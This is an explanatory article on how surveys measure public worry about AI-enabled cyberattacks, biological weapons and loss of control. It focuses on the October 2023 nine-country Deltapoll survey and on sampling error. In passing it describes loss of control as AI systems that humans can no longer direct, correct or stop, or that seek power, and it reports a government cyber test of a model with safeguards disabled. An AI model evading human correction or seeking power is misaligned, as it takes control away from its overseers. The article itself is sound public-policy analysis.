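# Public Worry About AI Cyberattacks, Biological Weapons and Loss of Control: How Surveys Measure and Compare It

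## How a poll turns worry about AI into a percentage

Pollsters in many countries ask people whether they use artificial intelligence (AI), what they hope for from it and what they fear. Some of the questions concern three large dangers: that people may use AI to carry out cyberattacks, that AI may help someone design a biological weapon, and that humans may lose control of AI systems. The British government asked adults in nine countries about all three in October 2023, for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. Polls like this one cover the lay public, meaning adults in general rather than AI researchers, officials or other specialists. Newspapers and ministers usually see the result as one number, the share of people who are worried. That share depends on what people think, but also on whom the pollsters reached, how they phrased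 the question and which answers they added together.

### The three risks

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computer systems or disable them, for example to steal data, lock an organisation's files until it pays a ransom, or cut off a power supply. AI helps attackers by finding weaknesses in software and writing the code that exploits them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research with guidance from over 100 experts, knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from beginning to end without human help. Their evidence stopped in late 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute set AI models to attack a practice company network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra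 succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The researchers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the same model.

A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism or a toxin to hurt people. Making one takes expert knowledge and practical skill, and people fear that a chatbot could supply the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues recount that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help beginners. It is harder to establish how much that help is worth in a laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the transcripts of a 2025 experiment in which beginners did laboratory work with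 AI advice. They found that models from mid-2025 had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate, though written advice is of limited use without hands-on experience. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for risky biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

Both of these are misuse risks: harm from people who deliberately use AI to do damage. Loss of control is the possibility that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, which can happen without an ill-meaning user. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They report that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others dismiss the whole scenario. On their 2025 evidence, AI systems still lacked the necessary abilities, but the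 length of task that a system could complete on its own had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) instead includes any failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, compared existing definitions and found that some include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent systems. A survey respondent who reads "humans losing control of AI" has no definition at hand and may picture anything from a program that ignores an instruction to the end of human rule.

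### What a question about AI risk measures

Pollsters can ask about more than worry. The questions in this table are invented, and all but one concern the same danger.

| What the pollster wants to know | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Worry | How worried are you, if at all, that someone will use AI to help make a biological weapon? |
| Perceived likelihood | How likely is it that someone will do this in the next ten years? |
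| Expected severity | If someone did, how much harm would the weapon cause? |
| Personal or societal harm | Would you expect the weapon to harm you or your family, or mainly other people? |
| Salience | What are the most important problems facing the country today? |
| Support for action | Should the law require companies to test whether their AI could help to make such a weapon? |

A person may think an attack is very unlikely but expect that it would kill millions if it happened. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes an October 2023 study in which 400 registered US voters rated the likelihood and severity of AI risks separately. They rated information warfare and loss of privacy among the most likely risks, and terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction and the collapse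 of civilisation among the most damaging.

A worry question combines how likely a danger is with how bad it would be. Dreksler and colleagues point out that pollsters seldom make clear whether respondents should allow for the likelihood or imagine that the danger has come true. Two people who both believe that a weapon would be terrible but will probably never exist can therefore answer differently, one "very worried" because of the harm and the other "not very worried" because of the low likelihood. The questions also usually don't specify who would be harmed, and evidence on another AI risk, unemployment, suggests that this matters. In a British poll of May 2023 that the review cites, 64% of adults thought that robots and AI would destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% were worried about the effect on their own current job. Most of them (59%) expected that humans would still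 mainly be doing their kind of work in 30 years.

Salience is how readily a risk comes to mind, or how high people place it among other problems. Pollsters can measure it with an unprompted question, which lets people name risks themselves. Nearly all worry questions are prompted, meaning they name the risk first. Public First, a British polling and research company, found relatively low awareness of biological weapons made with AI, and thought that public alarm could rise very rapidly as the dangers became more concrete. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which draws on some 28 surveys from that year, records high concern about AI, though under 1% of people called it the most important political issue. People can be sincerely worried about AI when a pollster brings it up but think mostly about other problems, such as rent, the rest of the time.

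AI can rank low even in a prompted question if the question covers many other risks. In a 2018 US survey, 2,000 adults rated a list of global risks, and AI came last for likelihood and second to last for impact. The questionnaire, *Appendix B*, had separate entries for "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence" and for large-scale cyberattacks, so a respondent who feared AI-enabled cyberattacks could have counted that fear under either.

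People can support action on AI without being very worried about it, since they may want safety tests simply as a precaution. Worried people may also withhold support if they doubt that a government would do the job well. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI policies, reported in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) that 83% of US voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 72% wanted to slow AI down. A person can believe that a catastrophe could happen while thinking it unlikely, so the 83% figure does not measure how many voters expect one.

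*AI Public Opinion Polling* collects 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries. Average agreement is 28% for questions about the perceived risk of extinction from AI, 49% for questions about concern over extinction or catastrophe, and 76% for questions about support for mandatory safety tests. The comparison is rough because the three groups of questions come from different sets of countries and pollsters, which may explain some of the spread.

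### From respondents to a percentage

Pollsters question a sample of the population, and the results depend on how they choose it. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from a list that covers the population, such as a list of addresses, so that each person has a known chance of selection. This is slow and expensive. Pollsters can instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys. They can set quotas for groups such as men and women or young and old, and invite members until the sample has the right number of each. Among 112 academic and other studies of AI opinion for which Dreksler and colleagues had information on sampling, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or similar adjustments, and 43% used online samples with neither.

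After the interviews, the pollster weights the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose adults under 35 make up 30% of a country but only 20% of a sample. The pollster counts each of them as 1.5 people and each older respondent as 0.875. If 60% of the younger group and 50% of the older group are worried, weighting moves the result from 52% to 53%. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster knows about and has figures for. People who join online panels may be more at ease with technology than other people of the same age and sex. That difference matters in a poll about AI, and weighting by age and sex doesn't remove it.

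The way a poll is conducted affects the answers. When interviewed by telephone or in person, some people give the answer they think respectable. Online polls remove the pressure to impress an interviewer, but nobody is there to notice a respondent who clicks at random. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 4–7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers that leaned towards the positive. Dreksler and colleagues cite this finding and add that in 2022 about 12% of respondents to an Ipsos poll claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician whom the company had made up. Small percentages in any poll therefore need care, because if 5% of respondents report a startling view, few of them may really hold it.

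Wording and order also affect the result. If a survey first explains how AI might help someone make a weapon and then asks about the risk, it gives respondents a reason to worry that they may not have had already. Some people tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence) or favour one part of any scale (response style). A question may also measure different things in different countries, in which case it lacks what statisticians call measurement invariance.

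The answer scale can also affect the percentage. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of adults thought that AI had more risks than benefits, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two equal. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites another British survey, from October 2023, in which 48% saw greater risks and 38% greater benefits, so at most 14% can have given a middle answer. The surveys differed in other ways, but many people who would have chosen the middle option in the first probably had to choose a side in the second.

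Offering a "don't know" option can also change the percentage. Without one, respondents who have never thought about AI and biological weapons will often give an answer anyway, and the pollster cannot tell it from a considered opinion. Only 11% of the survey questions that Dreksler and colleagues analysed offered the option.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by luck. The usual measure of that luck is the margin of error:

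margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the fraction of respondents who said they were worried, and n is the number of respondents. If each answer is counted as 1 (worried) or 0 (not worried), the answers have a variance of p(1−p), and the average of n independent answers has a variance of p(1−p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error. The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its center. With 1,000 respondents and p = 0.5, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1000), or about 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure.

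Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. The margin is about 7 points for a subgroup of 200, and about 4.4 points for the difference between two countries with 1,000 respondents each, which is enough to make many places in a ranking uncertain.

The margin of error strictly applies only to probability samples, and its simple formula only to those in which everyone had the same chance of selection. It measures the error that comes from drawing people at random. People on an opt-in panel select themselves, and the error that comes from who signs up does not shrink as the sample grows. A panel of 100,000 technology enthusiasts would have a tiny calculated margin but could still be far off from the views of the population. Many pollsters quote a margin for opt-in samples anyway, and it is safest to read it as the least error to expect.

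### One set of answers, several headlines

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults how worried they are that someone will use AI to launch a cyberattack. These invented results show how they might answer.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Very worried | 15% |
| Fairly worried | 40% |
| Not very worried | 20% |
| Not at all worried | 10% |
| Don't know | 15% |

Writers usually add the first two rows and report in the headline that "55% are worried". This sum is the net worried figure, though some pollsters use "net" for worried minus not worried, which here would give +25. In other polls, the second row may read "somewhat" instead of "fairly". A writer who leaves out the 150 people without an opinion has 550 worried people out of 850, and can report that "65% of those with a view are worried". A writer who uses only the top row can report that "only 15% are very worried".

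All three are accurate. The first two differ by ten points, about three times the margin of error, even though they come from the same set of answers. If the pollster had offered no "don't know" option and those 150 people had split evenly between "fairly" and "not very" worried, the net worried figure would have been 62.5%.

Merging the two answers can also change how countries rank. A second country with 25% very worried and 23% fairly worried would be seven points lower than the first on net worried but ten points higher on "very worried". Which country is more worried depends on whether mild worry should count as much as strong worry, and that is a matter of judgment. Readers who have the full breakdown can at least see that this judgment has to be made.

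### The research behind the numbers

Much of what is known about the quality of AI polling comes from AI SHARE (the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange), a database that researchers at Purdue University built with partners at other American universities. When Dreksler and colleagues used it for their 2025 review, it held 1,872 questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023, all in English. The review's figures on survey practice come from 189 studies of the general public, 92% of them academic publications, so they reflect university research more than the commercial and government polls that make the news.

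About 75% of the questions went only to people in the Global North, and 31% only to people in the United States. Fewer than 10% went only to people in the Global South. The review's summary of findings is also weighted towards North America and Europe, especially the United States and Britain, and the review warns against applying its conclusions elsewhere. Of the questions, 88% concerned knowledge and beliefs, and only 4% concerned emotional responses.

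Few pollsters have asked comparable samples the same question year after year, and without that, an apparent rise in worry may only reflect a change in wording. The reviewers knew of no long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. Germany had a detailed one, MeMo:KI, which surveyed about 1,000 people a month between 2020 and 2024, and British government bodies have run several shorter series. The polling company YouGov has for years repeated a narrower question about people's own jobs. The share of British adults who were worried that machines would take over their type of work rose from 18% in 2019 to 28% in early 2025, Dreksler and colleagues report.

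Validated measures, which researchers have tested to check that they measure what they are meant to, are also rare. Psychologists have developed several, including a Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale, but Dreksler and colleagues consider their practical benefits still unclear. Most surveys rely on single questions, and only 35% combine several into an index, which would reduce some of the noise in any one answer. When the database was first compiled, just 17% of the publications provided raw data, so outsiders can seldom recalculate the results from the separate answers.

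## The nine-country survey of October 2023

The British government's survey of October 2023 covered all three dangers in one questionnaire, used in nine countries in the same week. Readers can therefore compare the three worries, and compare countries, without allowing for differences between pollsters' questions. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) commissioned the survey from the polling company Deltapoll and published the results on 27 October, five days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. The UK Government (2023), which chaired the Summit, called it the first of its kind.

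### The people interviewed

Deltapoll interviewed 10,163 adults online between 9 and 13 October and weighted each country's answers to match its adult population. The last column of the table shows which answer was more common when Deltapoll asked whether AI had more risks or more benefits.

| Country | Adults interviewed | More common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,114 | More risks |
| France | 1,120 | More risks |
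| Germany | 1,164 | More risks |
| Italy | 1,136 | More benefits |
| Japan | 1,137 | More risks |
| Singapore | 1,134 | More benefits |
| South Korea | 1,142 | More benefits |
| United Kingdom | 1,090 | More risks |
| United States | 1,126 | More risks |

The samples were nearly the same size everywhere, so the results for Singapore are about as precise as those for the United States, which has more than 50 times as many people. A margin of error depends on sample size and hardly at all on population size. The CDEI did not explain in its summary how Deltapoll recruited the respondents. Companies that poll nine countries online in five days normally use opt-in panels, so the weaknesses of such panels probably apply here too.

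The more common answer was not necessarily a majority. "More risks" led by 48% to 38% in Britain and, as Dreksler and colleagues report, by 49% to 34% in the United States. To check whether such a lead could be due to luck, score each respondent 1 for "more risks", −1 for "more benefits" and 0 for anything else. The average score is the lead, and its margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

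Here a and b are the fractions who gave the two answers, and n is the number of respondents. The British lead is 10 points, give or take 5.5, and the American lead is 15 points, give or take 5.2. These margins are wider than the usual three points because a person who switches sides lowers one figure and raises the other. A lead of four or five points in any of the other seven countries could easily be due to chance. The CDEI did not give the size of those leads in its summary.

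### Worry about the three dangers

The CDEI reported that in "nearly all" the countries, more than half of respondents were worried about AI being used for cyberattacks, AI helping to design biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI. It did not name the exceptions in its summary and put the percentages for each country in separate data tables. The phrase could mean that one country fell just short of half on a single risk, or that two countries fell well short on all three. The 50% line can also make small differences look important, since 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of it even though the difference is within the margin of error for samples of this size.

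For two of the countries, Dreksler and colleagues give the net worried figures, which here add together "fairly" and "very" worried.

| Risk | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | 70% | 69% |
| AI-enabled biological weapons | 67% | 68% |
| Loss of control | 61% | 63% |

Britons and Americans answered almost identically, and in both countries loss of control came last. The same people rated all three risks, so the formula above also works for the gap between two worries, with a and b as the fractions worried about only the first and only the second. If every Briton worried about loss of control was also worried about cyberattacks, 9% were worried about cyberattacks but not loss of control, and the nine-point gap between the two has a margin of 1.7 points. If the two groups overlapped as little as possible given the totals, 39%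 were worried only about cyberattacks and 30% only about loss of control, and the margin is 4.9 points. The gap is larger than its margin in both cases. The three-point gap between cyberattacks and biological weapons has a margin of between 1.0 and 4.7 points, so the order of those two in Britain is uncertain.

The order of the worries may also depend on how Deltapoll described them. Dreksler and colleagues refer to attacks on "critical infrastructure", such as power and water supplies, and to loss of control of "power-seeking" AI systems, which try to gain influence or resources for themselves. The CDEI used neither phrase in its summary. An attack on the power supply sounds worse than an unspecified cyberattack, and a power-seeking machine may sound like science fiction to some people.

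A different kind of question produced a different ranking of the dangers. The UK government runs a separate survey of British attitudes to data and AI, and *The tide is changing* (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023) announced its third wave. In August and September 2023, respondents chose up to three of the greatest risks from a list of nine. Dreksler and colleagues report that 45% chose the loss of jobs, 34% humans losing control of AI, and 23% the use of AI for cybercrime and terrorism. Loss of control was 11 points ahead of cybercrime and terrorism in this survey, but nine points behind cyberattacks in the October survey.

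The two results are compatible. A respondent who rates each risk separately can say "fairly worried" every time, but one who can pick only three has to leave most of them out. Many people may be mildly worried about cyberattacks while a smaller number regard loss of control as one of the most serious problems. The wording also differed, as one item combined cybercrime with terrorism and the other covered only cyberattacks.

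People who say they are worried about AI's dangers may not feel strongly about AI. When Deltapoll asked Britons and Americans which emotions described their feelings about AI, "nervous" was one of the three most common choices, along with "hopeful" and "excited". Fewer than 30% chose "nervous" in either country, although more than 60% were worried about each of the three dangers. Respondents also saw uses for AI, and across the nine countries they rated detecting crime in surveillance footage and diagnosing illness as the most useful.

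### Independent tests and a safety institute

Deltapoll also asked whether independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore, and was 73% in the United States. Among Britons, 6% disagreed, as did 7% of Americans. Support for a government-backed institute to evaluate powerful AI was lower, ranging from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, with 62% in Britain and 52% in the United States.

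The institute did better when Deltapoll asked whom people would trust with overall responsibility for AI safety. It was the most popular choice in seven of the nine countries, according to *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a UK Government press release issued the day the results came out. Trust in technology companies was much weaker. Dreksler and colleagues report that 42% of Britons trusted them to make sure their AI was safe and 50% did not, while 48% of Americans did and 44% did not. Many other bodies, including governments, were trusted as little as the companies or less. Respondents may have liked the institute partly because it sounded independent of both companies and politicians, even though the question described it as government-backed.

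These high figures are better evidence that few people object to AI safety testing than that many would make sacrifices for it. Dreksler and colleagues observe that surveys seldom mention a policy's drawbacks, such as slower access to new products or higher public spending. It is easy to favour a safety test when the question mentions no drawbacks.

### The statement on extinction

Another of Deltapoll's questions came from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023 for experts and public figures to sign. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer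 science. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. So did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google, but nobody from Meta, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong.

In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They hoped the statement would make the subject easier to discuss. Because it was one short sentence, people could sign it without agreeing on how likely extinction was or what governments should do. This makes it an awkward survey question, since a respondent can agree either because extinction seems likely or because even a tiny chance of it deserves attention. The agree-or-disagree format may also raise the share who agree,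 because some people tend to agree with any statement they are given.

Agreement in Deltapoll's survey ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation described this as "broad agreement", which is generous for Germany, where more people neither agreed nor disagreed or gave no view (at least 47%) than agreed. In South Korea, that share was at least 31%.

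At least 31% of Britons also took neither side on the question about human extinction, because agreement in Britain cannot have been higher than South Korea's 56%. Only 18% of Britons took neither side on independent testing, and only 8% on whether they trusted technology companies. The three questions may have offered different answer options, which would explain some of the difference. It is also plausible that fewer people have a settled opinion about human extinction than about technology companies.

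The gap between Germany and South Korea is also hard to interpret because of the undecided respondents. Among Germans who took a side, at least 75% agreed (40 out of 53). Among South Koreans, it was at least 81% (56 out of 69). If only 8% of Germans disagreed, the German share would be 83%. The 16-point gap in the published figures may therefore reflect how readily people in each country take a side more than their opinions about extinction.

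It is also not certain what respondents read, because the CDEI's summary quotes the sentence without the words "from AI". This may be a slip in the summary. If the questionnaire also left them out, respondents could have been agreeing that preventing human extinction in general should be a priority, though most would probably have guessed the meaning in a survey about AI.

Agreement with the same sentence has varied widely in other polls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two earlier results. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Kestin and Soares then surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026, in which Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently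 advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Most of that audience already agreed when they arrived, so the figures mainly reflect who chose to attend.

The July poll is the most useful comparison with Deltapoll's survey because both covered the American public and were only three months apart. Deltapoll's highest figure for any country was 56%, so its American figure was at least 14 points below the July result. The margin of error for that difference is about four points. A real fall of that size in three months seems unlikely, and differences in method are a more plausible explanation. YouGov polled voters while Deltapoll polled all adults, and the wording, answer options or preceding questions may also have differed. A 14-point difference is nearly as large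 as the gap between the highest and lowest countries in Deltapoll's survey.

### Optimistic countries and support for safeguards

The countries that were more positive about AI were often the most supportive of precautions. Respondents in Singapore, Italy and South Korea saw more benefits than risks, yet Singapore tied for the highest support for independent testing, Italy had the highest for the safety institute and South Korea had the highest for the extinction statement. Support was lowest in Japan (for testing and the institute) and Germany (for the statement), where more people saw risks.

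One explanation is that people who expect a lot from AI also want it tested. Another is that people in some countries are more inclined to agree with survey statements whatever they say, a tendency called acquiescence. Those countries would then score high on all three questions even if their people cared no more about safety than anyone else. The published results do not settle which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. Either way, a single question is not enough to rank these countries from most to least worried.

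### Which differences are larger than luck

With between 1,090 and 1,164 respondents per country, the margin of error for a result near 50% is 2.9 or 3.0 points. For a gap between two countries, the two sampling errors combine:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If both results are near 50%, this comes to about 4.2 points. The table applies the formula to seven pairs of published figures.

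| Question | Countries | Gap in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | UK 76%, Japan 59% | 17 | ±3.8 |
| Extinction statement | South Korea 56%, Germany 40% | 16 | ±4.0 |
| Safety institute | Italy 65%, Japan 51% | 14 | ±4.0 |
| Safety institute | UK 62%, US 52% | 10 | ±4.1 |
| Independent testing | UK 76%, US 73% | 3 | ±3.6 |
| Safety institute | Italy 65%, UK 62% | 3 | ±4.0 |
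| Worry about cyberattacks | UK 70%, US 69% | 1 | ±3.8 |

The first four gaps are well outside their margins of error, and the last three are inside them. Italy ranked first in support for the safety institute, but Britain may have been level or slightly ahead. Majorities of the samples in Japan (51%) and the United States (52%) also favoured the institute, but the true figure in either country could have been below half.

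The first three rows need a stricter test because they compare the highest country with the lowest. If nine countries held identical views, one would still rank first and another last by chance. Each result near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the highest and lowest of nine such results would differ on average by about three standard errors, or 4.4 points. The gap would exceed 6.5 points in one survey out of 20. The observed gaps of 14 to 17 points also pass this test.

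Weighting usually makes the true margins larger, because a few heavily weighted respondents can move the result. In Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025, the simple formula gives a margin of 1.8 points, but the margin after weighting was 2.7, about one and a half times as large. The effect was probably stronger there than in Deltapoll's survey, because the researchers deliberately interviewed extra people from several small groups and then weighted them down. If Deltapoll's margins grew by the same factor, the usual margin for a gap would be about six points and the stricter limit for first and last place just under ten. The first four gaps in the table would still be larger than the limits that apply to them.

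None of these margins covers panel bias. If online respondents were more supportive of AI testing than the rest of the population by the same amount in every country, all the percentages would be too high but the gaps between countries would be right. The gaps are misleading only if the bias differs between countries. Bias could produce the whole 14-point difference between Italy and Japan if, for example, the Italian figure were seven points too high and the Japanese figure seven points too low. Differences in recruitment alone probably would not cause errors that large, but together with differences in translation and in how readily people agree, they could account for a good part of the gap.

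So Japan's lower support for testing and for an institute, Germany's lower agreement with the extinction statement, and Americans' hesitation about an institute are probably real differences in how people answered. It is less certain that their opinions differ by as much.

### The sponsor, the timing and the choice of countries

The CDEI, which sponsored the survey, had a direct interest in the subject because it was part of the government department responsible for science and technology, and the government was preparing both the Summit and a safety institute. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October. The next day, in a press release that also presented the safety policies of six AI companies, the UK Government cited the 62% of Britons who supported such a body. It gave the full range of results for independent testing but left out the lower support for the institute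 in Japan (51%) and the United States (52%).

None of this makes the percentages wrong. Deltapoll finished its interviews 13 days before Sunak's announcement, so respondents could not have been reacting to it. The CDEI also released the data tables, which include results unflattering to governments, such as the public's low trust in them. The sponsor is more likely to have influenced which questions were asked. The three worries closely match two topics on the Summit's agenda, the misuse of AI and loss of control. Jobs are not among the three, although the British chose jobs more often than any other risk in the government's own survey a few weeks earlier. The October results show that many people were worried about the dangers the government wanted to discuss, but not whether people considered those dangers the most important ones to discuss.

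Dreksler and colleagues describe the institute in the question as international, whereas Sunak announced a British one. Respondents who liked the idea of countries testing AI together might have been more or less enthusiastic about one government doing it alone, so the 62% figure is only indirect evidence of support for the institute Britain set up.

Warnings about AI were common in the news that autumn and may have briefly raised worry. British polling suggests the warnings had not changed what people associated with AI. In the week of the Summit, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society. Both figures were almost unchanged from an earlier poll. However, the question measured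 what came to mind first, and a person who thinks first of jobs may still become more worried about biological weapons after reading about them.

In the United States, the share of adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to Pew figures that Dreksler and colleagues cite. Deltapoll conducted its interviews two months later, when ChatGPT had been public for less than a year. The AI systems of late 2023 were far less capable than today's, and few respondents had much experience with them. The results are best treated as a starting point for comparison, since they are too old to describe what these publics think now.

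The choice of countries also limits the conclusions. Seven of the nine belong to the G7 group of large, wealthy democracies, and the other two, Singapore and South Korea, are rich too. Together the nine have only about a tenth of the world's population, and they don't include China or India. The selection was sensible for a government that wanted to know how its partners' voters felt about AI safety. All nine later appeared, with Australia and the European Union, in the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

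In an October 2022 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents in India and 74% in China thought that current safeguards were enough to make AI safe, compared with 30% in Britain and the United States and 13% in Japan. The 67-point gap between India and Japan is about four times the largest gap that the CDEI reported among its nine countries. Deltapoll's results therefore show some of the variety among rich countries and should not be read as world opinion.

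### Later surveys

No later survey appears to have put the same three questions to the same nine countries. *AI Public Opinion Polling* groups only 12 questions under superintelligence and loss of control, from three organisations and ten countries. The nearest successor may be a 15-country poll by Public First, which GZERO Media (2026) reported on in June. It covered all of Deltapoll's nine countries except Italy and South Korea. Loss of human control, misuse by bad actors and job losses were among the most common fears, but nothing indicates that Public First repeated Deltapoll's wording.

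The survey has not been repeated, so nobody can say with confidence whether worry about the three dangers has risen or fallen in these countries. Comparing its results with those of a different survey can easily mislead. In October 2023, more Italians saw benefits in AI than risks, but in spring 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Italians may have become more anxious in those 18 months, or they may equally have held the same mixed views throughout, expecting AI to do more good than harm while feeling uneasy about how quickly it was spreading.

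## Rating several AI risks side by side: surveys in the United States and Australia

Deltapoll asked about only three dangers, so its results can't show how cyberattacks or loss of control rank against other things people fear from AI, such as unemployment, surveillance or fake videos. Researchers in the United States and Australia have used longer lists of risks, each list rated on a single scale. Some asked how likely each risk was, others how important or how worrying, and the same risk can rank high on one measure and low on another.

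### Likelihood and importance in 2018

In an early survey of this kind, conducted in 2018, 2,000 American adults placed AI near the bottom of a list of global risks. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed the survey, and YouGov carried it out. The scores are out of date because they predate ChatGPT by more than four years, but the design is still useful because it separates judgments that a single question about worry combines.

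Zhang and Dafoe listed 13 "governance challenges", meaning problems with AI that companies and governments might have to manage. Each respondent saw five of them, chosen at random, and estimated the chance that each would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. They also rated how important it was to manage each problem carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). These are some of the average scores from *Appendix C*, with each item's rank among the 13.

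| Challenge | Likelihood in the US | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% (1st) | 2.56 (joint 4th) |
| Data privacy | 67% (3rd) | 2.62 (1st) |
| Cyberattacks using AI | 66% (4th) | 2.59 (2nd) |
| Unemployment caused by technology | 62% (5th) | 2.50 (12th) |
| Value alignment | 60% (joint 7th) | 2.55 (6th) |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 55% (12th) | 2.47 (13th) |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% (13th) | 2.58 (3rd) |

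Value alignment means making AI systems act in line with human values. Cyberattacks scored high on both likelihood and importance, while failures of critical AI systems scored low on both. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, came last for likelihood but third for importance.

A rank correlation summarises how far two rankings agree:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

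Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and k is the number of items. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the 13 challenges it is about 0.33, so Americans' ranking of the problems by likelihood only weakly matched their ranking by importance.

Some of that disagreement is noise, because the importance scores hardly differ, ranging from 2.47 to 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 3. About 770 people rated each challenge, so the margin of error for a gap between two scores would be at most about 0.11, if everybody chose either 0 or 3, and nearer 0.07 with a more ordinary spread of answers. Cyberattacks therefore probably did matter more to people than failures of AI systems, which scored 0.12 lower, but third place and tenth place are only 0.06 apart. The safest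 reading is that people thought autonomous weapons were less likely than the other problems but no less important.

The question about importance may also have been too easy to agree with. Few people will say that it doesn't matter whether companies and governments manage a problem, so nearly every item scores near the top of the scale. Zhang and Dafoe also multiplied likelihood by importance to get a combined score. Because likelihood varied much more than importance, the combined ranking is close to the ranking by likelihood alone, with cyberattacks fourth and AI failures last.

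The ranking also changed with where the harm would occur. When respondents estimated the chance of large numbers of people being affected around the world, the figure for autonomous weapons rose by 7.6 points to 62%, the biggest rise for any item. This moved autonomous weapons from last place to about ninth, presumably because Americans pictured them killing people in other countries. The figure for cyberattacks rose by 3.2 points.

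### AI among 15 global risks

Before the questions about AI, the same respondents rated five of 15 global risks, again chosen at random. *Appendix B* defines a global risk as something that could have a significant negative impact on at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents estimated the chance of each risk happening within ten years, then rated its impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

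| Global risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks | 68% (2nd) | 2.85 (4th) |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% (13th) | 3.04 (1st) |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% (joint 14th) | 2.33 (13th) |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% (joint 14th) | 2.29 (14th) |

Synthetic biology, which covers techniques such as genetic engineering, tied with AI for last place on likelihood. The rank correlation between likelihood and impact across the 15 risks is about 0.25. Weapons of mass destruction, which included biological weapons, account for much of the difference between the two rankings. People expected them to do the most damage but rated only AI and synthetic biology as less likely.

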